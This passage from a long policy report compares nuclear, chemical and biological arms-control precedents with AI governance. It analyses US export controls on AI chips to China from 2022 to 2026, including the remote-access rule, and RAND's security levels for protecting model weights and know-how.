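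The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy spoke of and today's nine overstates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a danger while arguing for a test ban. Some countries, such as Sweden, were already moving away from the bomb before they signed, and American allies had a nuclear power to protect them. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop weapons work. Countries that badly wanted a bomb could stay out of the treaty, which makes the members' record look better. Still, the inspections let neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil reassure each other, which promises alone probably could not have done.

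The failures were of several kinds:

- **Iraq** built a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites and finding nothing wrong. After the Gulf War exposed it, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have brought it into force.
- **North Korea** declared too little plutonium, and IAEA measurements revealed the discrepancy in 1992. Other governments spent the next decade failing to agree on an effective response. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
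- **Pakistan** got round the suppliers. The engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.
- **The suppliers** also bent their own rules. In 2008 they exempted India from their main condition for nuclear trade, at American urging, although India's test was the reason they had founded the group.

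Countries without nuclear weapons also say that the five recognized nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. Gallagher and colleagues still judge that the cooperative methods in the nuclear field, though weaker than some people wanted, were more stable and successful than Cold War efforts to deny conventional military technology. The comparison is a little unfair to CoCom, which had to keep technology from a superpower, while most NPT members had no firm intention of building a bomb.

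### Two scales for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe's framework helps to explain why the nuclear treaty got inspectors and the biological one did not. They judge distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, by the technology's physical appearance, how much its military and civilian development paths overlap, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly civilian equipment can become military. They score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply it spreads.

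Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But nuclear technology is not widely integrated into the rest of the economy and the military, so states can open it to inspection with limited risk to their security. Biology was in a similar position until about 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began and the civilian uses of biology started to multiply.

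| | Telling military from civilian use | Integration in armed forces | Integration in civilian economy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Hard | Low | Low | Inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | Low | High | Ban without verification |
| Chemical technology | Hard | Low | High | Ban with inspections |
| AI models | Hard, but perhaps open to change | High and rising | High | None |
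| AI data centres | Easy to see, hard to tell what they run | Rising | High | None |

The first three rows follow Vaynman and Volpe's scores. They did not score AI in their 2023 study, so the row on models reflects their later judgement and the row on data centres is an interpretation of the wider debate.

Biotechnology and chemical technology have the same scores, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system and the biological treaty has none, so the scores alone can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that inspectors can track quantities of chemicals. A small sample of microbes can multiply into a large stock, so inspectors learn little from measuring how much a site holds.

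Technologies can also move along the scales. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from the rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, along with better satellites, helped make SALT I possible. Spacecraft moved the other way, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

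### Where AI belongs

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is highly integrated into civilian life, but there is disagreement about whether outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI, or observe AI development at all.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is the most pessimistic. It rates AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable, AI itself as unobservable because it is software, and the barriers to entry as low. It rates nuclear technology as separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels, whereas Vaynman and Volpe consider its civilian and military uses hard to tell apart. The low rating for entry barriers also fits people who download a finished model better than companies that train frontier AI, which need enormous numbers of chips.

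In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe again place AI in the dead zone, where arms control is hardest. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to the models themselves, but they think governments and companies could make military AI easier to recognise by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or by adding technical watermarks that civilian models lack. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) suggests that highly specialised military models might also be distinguishable because of their narrow scope.

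Such a separation happened with missiles, though only as a by-product of armed forces moving them into silos to protect them from attack. With AI, armed forces have a strong reason to keep using commercial models, which improve quickly and which others pay to develop. A watermark proves that a marked system is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies with a shared interest in keeping military and civilian AI distinct, but it would help most with members who already wanted to comply.

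Daley's assessment of the hardware is more hopeful, though still mixed. A large training cluster is an industrial installation that draws a lot of power, which makes it easier to find than a biological laboratory. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a close inspection could reveal a great deal unrelated to an agreement.

### Can chips stand in for fissile material?

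Nuclear safeguards work because every bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce, hard to make and measurable. A common objection to copying them is that AI has no equivalent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that nuclear weapons are physical and need large infrastructure, while AI is digital. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, but no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. NIPP (2026) similarly argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that doesn't suit the counting and capping of arms control, and that the real competition is over inputs such as computing, chip factories and talent.

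The usual reply is that one of those inputs, the advanced chip, can partly fill the role that nuclear material plays in non-proliferation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds four parallels between the two: both are dual-use, require large investments, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
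|---|---|---|
| Needed for | Every nuclear weapon | Training frontier AI and running it at scale |
| Users | Few, mostly under state control | Many commercial customers |
| Detection at borders | Gives off radiation | No comparable signal |
| Amount that matters | Set by physics | Falls as algorithms improve |
| After the product exists | Each new bomb needs more material | Copies of the weights need no new training |

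The differences in the last two rows weaken the nuclear analogy most. The IAEA can use the same threshold for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A limit on training compute would need regular revision since, as Daley notes, more efficient algorithms could let a permitted training run produce a model that the limit was supposed to prevent. Once a model exists, its owner can also send the weights abroad without moving any chips. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it, so hardware controls are better at slowing the development of new frontier models than the spread of existing ones.

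Chemical weapons control may be the closer precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sorts chemicals by risk and inspects the plants that handle the more dangerous ones, including ingredients that ordinary industry uses in bulk. Chips are also commercial goods with many legitimate buyers. The chemical treaty suggests that wide civilian use need not rule out inspection if there is a physical input to count. For AI, this holds only as long as dangerous models need large numbers of advanced chips. If developers learn to train them on small clusters of ordinary hardware, inspectors will face much the same problem as in biology.

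## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States stopped exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. Over the next four years it tightened these controls several times, traded some of them away, and finally extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing office, runs the controls.

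| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip and equipment rules | Ended sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China |
| October 2023 | Revised rules | Ended sales of the versions Nvidia had made for China |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more machines |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Planned worldwide licensing, which never took effect |
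| April to July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Stopped sales of a weaker chip, then allowed them |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | Opened sales of a much stronger chip, under licence |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricted the renting of chips outside China |

### Four chokepoints

An AI chip passes through several companies in different countries, and a few of them are very hard to replace.

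Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier AI. Design is probably the weakest chokepoint, because Chinese firms such as Huawei design their own capable AI chips. They have more trouble getting those chips made. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use ASML's older machines, which can print small features by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

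The last chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. A processor running a large model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so faster memory can matter as much as faster arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory.

Most of these companies are not American, but their products depend on American software, machines or parts. The United States uses this dependence to claim authority over foreign-made goods through its foreign direct product rule. If TSMC uses American tools to make a restricted chip, it needs an American licence to send the chip to China.

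### The first rules and the chips built to fit them

The 2022 rule restricted a chip if it was above two limits, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS now calls its measure of processing power total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

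2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast and the bit length is twice as large, which gives the same result.

The limit for processing power was 4,800. Nvidia's older A100, at 4,992, was just above it, and the H100 was far above it. The limit for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the A100 and H100 for AI work but were legal because they exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

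CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for treating the speed of these connections as a key chokepoint when manufacturers could easily get round it. BIS also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

The equipment controls had a similar problem. They were meant to keep Chinese factories from making advanced processors at what the industry calls 14 or 16 nanometres and below. But in September 2023, Huawei's new phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

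In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It restricted any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, which ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China. A second test, based on TPP per square millimetre, was meant to stop sellers from avoiding the limit by dividing a restricted chip into several smaller ones. The controls were also extended to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

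Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under another of the new limits, 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's. This made the H20 good for running large models, though poor for training them.

Rhodium Group's *All In* calls the 2023 rules a big bet that companies and allies would eventually stop resisting, and that China would not find substitutes fast enough. Two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, did restrict exports of some of their chip-making equipment in 2023. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with similar controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes these exemptions as a reward for cooperation. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore as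 well as China.

### Chips for minerals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, largely exempted close allies, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. Industry and several partner governments protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it did not issue a replacement for another eighteen months.

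The chip controls became part of a wider trade dispute. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to a US chip rule issued that month. In April 2025 it answered new US tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Western carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

The same month, the United States stopped sales of the H20, and in May it restricted chip-design software. It lifted both restrictions in July, after China agreed to release more magnets. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 had been part of the deal. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, an arrangement that is hard to explain on security grounds.

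In a second round that autumn, the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea on 30 October 2025 to suspend both measures for a year. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) attributes part of the American retreat to Chinese control of these supplies. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

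### The H200

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both have a TPP of 15,832, almost seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 2022 limit. BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25% duty.

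Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed the proposed conditions for chip sales to Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their edits to American officials. It is unclear whether the officials adopted any of the edits. By the end of May 2026, the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including some on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military links.

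Few of the chips arrived. The Chinese government was now restricting imports itself, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, when Beijing loosened its restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these were meant for Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

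In November Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China altogether. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the decision was final, according to a Reuters report relayed in izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips instead paid to use them remotely in data centres abroad, often in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

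BIS released a rule to restrict this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from certain countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100 the threshold works out at

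12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre could therefore provide 757 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, without crossing the threshold. One more would raise the total to 12,000,656. Press reports rounded the limit to about 750 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalents for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
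|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low for frontier AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The 2,048 chips had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

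The threshold looks even stranger when compared with the H200 policy, because a Chinese company with an allowance of 100,000 H200s had permission to buy more than 130 times as much computing power as an overseas data centre could rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Different parts of the government may have written the two policies, which would help explain the mismatch. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the remote-access rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

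#### Whom it covers

The restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted too. BIS adds up the computing power that all such customers get from one data centre, or from several that share work over a network.

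The obligations fall on chip suppliers and on whoever holds the chips later. A supplier selling to a data centre operator has to find out who the operator's customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. An operator also needs a licence if it begins renting restricted amounts to Chinese companies, even years after buying its chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

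The rule has two notable gaps. Operators may provide computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence no matter who will use them, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

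The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design firm Sophgo after a chip it had made for the firm appeared in a Huawei AI processor. Manufacturers must now apply for a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised. Designers from Israel, a close American partner, can't qualify as authorised either, so they will need individual approval.

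#### The dispute over legal authority

American export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received none of these. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but the Senate did not. The earlier advice and the support for the bill make it harder for BIS to argue now that it already had this power.

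BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). It has a reasonable argument for the part that applies to new shipments, because a chip sent to Malaysia is an export, and the United States has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them.

Chips already abroad are harder to regulate. BIS treats a change in how an operator uses its chips as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the chips never move. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for current operators would lift.

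BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. The October 2023 rule restricted chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now interprets this to cover chips in any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It has invited violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and National Law Review is scornful, since many operators had built their businesses on BIS's earlier advice.

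#### China's response

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* interprets this as patience. A researcher at the ministry said Beijing still had many options and was waiting for the United States to decide what it wanted.

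Politics in Washington gave Beijing a reason to wait. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips. He returned on 23 November with Trump's support.

### Evidence on Chinese computing power

According to the newest evidence, China bought few American chips when the United States allowed it to. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number the United States had approved by May. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips already led the Chinese market.

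Chinese demand for American chips, including the H200, was evidently strong. China's government was limiting imports, and Chinese developers were renting similar chips abroad. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the United States could close both routes completely, and China found no replacement, China would have about 60% of the computing power in the forecast.

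The amount of smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, from the Romanian site Ziare.com.

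Enforcement has been slow. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but BIS did not blacklist it until November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a crisis with China. Licensed sales have also supplied a buyer on the American blacklist. Reuters found that the buyer, a Chinese university with close military ties, bought H200s in October 2026.

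Chinese production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, it would make fewer chips in a year than the United States approved for China in six months, and the 910C is somewhat weaker than an H200.

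China's stock of computing power was also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its data set of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. The data set covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so China's true share could be higher.

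### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two open-weight models, which anyone may download. That result is weak evidence about the lag in other abilities.

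China's seven-month lag behind the US in AI doesn't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them. Opponents can cite it as proof that the controls failed, while supporters can reply that China has not caught up despite enormous effort.

Gan's model, in which leaked knowledge closes a share δ of the gap each month, makes this easier to see. Let r be the follower's own research as a share of the leader's pace. The gap stays constant when the follower moves as fast as the leader:

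r + δ × gap = 1, so gap = (1 − r) ÷ δ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, which makes the gap seven months. If free access to chips would have raised China's r to 0.6, the gap would have been four months without the controls, so the controls added three months. If free access would have raised r only to 0.35, the gap would have been six and a half months, so the controls added two weeks. A seven-month gap is therefore consistent with either a large or a small effect from the controls.

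Leakage is probably substantial. American companies release models that others can study, researchers publish methods, and a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. All of this helps a follower with few chips stay fairly close to the leader.

The controls also took time to have any effect. Chinese developers trained for years on chips they had bought before October 2022, or on the H800s that the first rule allowed, so the training runs of 2023 and 2024 were a weak test of the controls. Comparing the best models also doesn't show how many copies each country can run, and a shortage of chips may affect that number more than it affects the quality of the best models.

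### The case for the controls

Supporters argue first that fewer chips mean slower progress. Developers use computing power both to test ideas and to train the finished model, so a shortage slows research at every stage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. His statement is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

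A developer with ten times as many chips can keep much of its advantage even if scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, as critics of the controls usually argue. DeepSeek trained V3 with far fewer chips than American companies were using at the time, but it published its methods. Efficient methods also work on large clusters, so developers with more chips can adopt them too.

The second argument for the controls is that they limit how much China can use AI. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run roughly five times as many copies. As AI systems take on long tasks in research, business and cyber operations, the number of copies may become a large part of national power. This argument holds even if the gap between the best models closes, and it is probably the stronger of the two today.

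The controls are more likely to limit the Chinese economy as a whole than a particular weapon, because an army can reserve the chips it needs for planning or targeting even when the country is short of them. This complicates the American claim that the controls are narrowly about military advantage.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* applies the same reasoning to the H200, warning that sales would give China more high-end chips than it could otherwise get and help it build better frontier models. Supporters answer that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. That dependence would be useful only if the United States were prepared to cut off supplies later, and the Chinese government limited purchases partly to avoid that risk.

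### The case against

Critics say the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that the controls often increase China's self-reliance and research spending, which makes their long-term effect questionable. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy Huawei's AI chips because Nvidia's were better. Afterwards, Huawei had large customers that could not buy elsewhere, and their orders paid for improvements.

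China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015. When the United States relaxed the controls in 2025 and 2026 and offered to sell China the H20 and H200, China restricted purchases of them. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway, and relaxing them did not reverse it. The objection that controls encourage self-sufficiency is also weaker for equipment controls than for chip controls, because equipment controls slow the Chinese factories that would make the substitutes.

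Lost revenue is easier to measure. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, 13% of its total, and the H20 ban alone forced the company to write off $4.5 billion. Nvidia argues that revenue from China pays for research, and that Chinese programmers who switch to Huawei's software may never return. While chips are scarce, however, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it cannot sell to China. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

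Allies and partners bear some of the cost of a policy they did not choose. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. Malaysia and Singapore built data centres under rules that BIS has since reinterpreted, and BIS can respond with import restrictions if it decides that a country tolerates evasion. Some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. Defenders of the policy can argue that pressure has worked so far, since both governments adopted their own controls in 2023. Its continued success may depend on Washington keeping to its own rules, because it is hard to ask a Dutch company to give up sales in China while the American government takes a share of Nvidia's sales there.

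Retaliation is the most serious drawback of the chip controls. China imposed its minerals ban in direct response to the chip rule of December 2024, and its control of magnets helped it regain access to the H20 chip seven months later. It imposed the rare-earth controls of April 2025 in response to tariffs, so the chip controls were not the only cause of the conflict. But once China had shown that it could stop foreign factories, every later American restriction risked more damaging retaliation. Supporters of the controls reply that other sources of these minerals can be developed, but new mines and refineries take years to build, and until then China can threaten to stop supplies again.

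China complained to the World Trade Organization about the 2022 rules. Liu and Lee argue that commercial or dual-use AI chips do not qualify for the security exception in world trade law. The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself what its security requires, so a ruling against it would probably change little.

### What carries over from CoCom

The chip controls have expanded over time, as CoCom's lists did. In 2022 BIS based them on how powerful a chip was and how quickly it exchanged data. By 2026 it was also considering who owned the companies that rented time on the chips. Restricted goods reached the Soviet Union through neutral countries and front companies, and the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases suggest that an embargo on chips has the same weakness. BIS depends heavily, as CoCom's members did, on what sellers choose to find out about their buyers.

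The allies are again disagreeing about export controls. CoCom's members had at least agreed on the embargo, whereas the United States now sets most of the rules itself and applies them to other countries' companies. This is quicker than negotiating, but European governments defied the United States when it claimed similar authority over their companies in the pipeline dispute of the 1980s.

Supply conditions favour denial much more today than they did against the Soviet Union. Firms in many countries could make the machine tools that the Soviets wanted, but only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A smuggled chip also helps less than a smuggled machine tool did, because an AI developer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones appear.

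China is a far more capable target than the Soviet Union was. Soviet factories often failed to use the technology they bought or stole. SMIC, by contrast, made 7-nanometre chips with machines that Western officials had thought inadequate, and DeepSeek competed with American developers using chips that Nvidia had weakened. The same delay is therefore harder to achieve against China, and more likely to end with a real competitor.

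China can also retaliate. In 2025 it withheld rare earths and within four months made the United States lift some of its export controls. The Soviet Union never won relief from the US embargo this way. The Soviet bloc traded little with CoCom's members and had nothing comparable to China's hold on rare-earth magnets.

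## Keeping model weights and know-how secret

Chip controls limit how much computing power China can buy or rent, but an American model, or the knowledge of how to build one, can cross a border without any chips. A developer's model weights are files that a thief can copy whole. Know-how, meaning the methods for building and training models, spreads through people, documents and conversations. A model's behaviour can also leak, because any customer can observe it and collect the model's answers.

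### Weights

Stolen weights give a thief the finished model with no further research. Weights are also the easiest of the three to guard, because a developer can keep them in a few data centres and limit how fast data leaves. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a million megabytes. If the data centre lets out 1 megabyte a second, the developer has nearly 12 days to notice the theft before the copy is complete.

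*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of key computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
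| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

RAND's security levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. Level 4 covers operations that leading states can run more than a hundred times a year, while level 5 covers the handful that matter most to the most capable states. A government that thought frontier AI decisive would presumably include the theft of a rival's best model in that handful. RAND defines even level 5 only as security that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most such attempts.

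Laboratories publish little about their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said that the security around its newest model was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. That aim falls below RAND's level 4. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers still sometimes had weights on their laptops, although level 2 requires a developer to keep them only on servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably have most of the basic measures of levels 1 and 2.

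Level 5 is still largely a plan. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach that level. Suitable buildings, cleared staff and trustworthy suppliers can each take years to arrange, and some measures may need government help. On this evidence, a frontier developer can probably keep its weights from most criminals but not from a great power that makes stealing them a priority.

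### Know-how

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that learned eight months' worth of new methods would gain about as much as it would from doubling its computing power. It could also reuse the methods in every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. It would still need chips, data and engineers to use the methods.

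Limits on outgoing data do little to protect an idea that can be explained in a short conversation. The RAND team listed 44 ways in which know-how could leak, six of them new since the report on weights. The 20 experts it consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident at a conference or a party. Deliberate theft can also go unnoticed. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, while building ties with Chinese companies. Google did not find out until late 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

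The main defence is to divide the work so that nobody knows all of it. At level 5, staff could not belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a problem in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would work better but badly hurt productivity, and they disagreed about whether the secrets justified that loss.

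Secrecy also does not stop a rival from finding the same method independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The benefits of some of the most valuable methods appear only in large experiments, so a country short of chips would be slower to find or confirm those methods.

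A product can also reveal an idea. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but once o1 was on sale, competitors knew that the approach worked, much as every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published an account of its training method. Less visible training methods may stay secret for longer, but a lead that rests on know-how alone probably lasts months more often than years.

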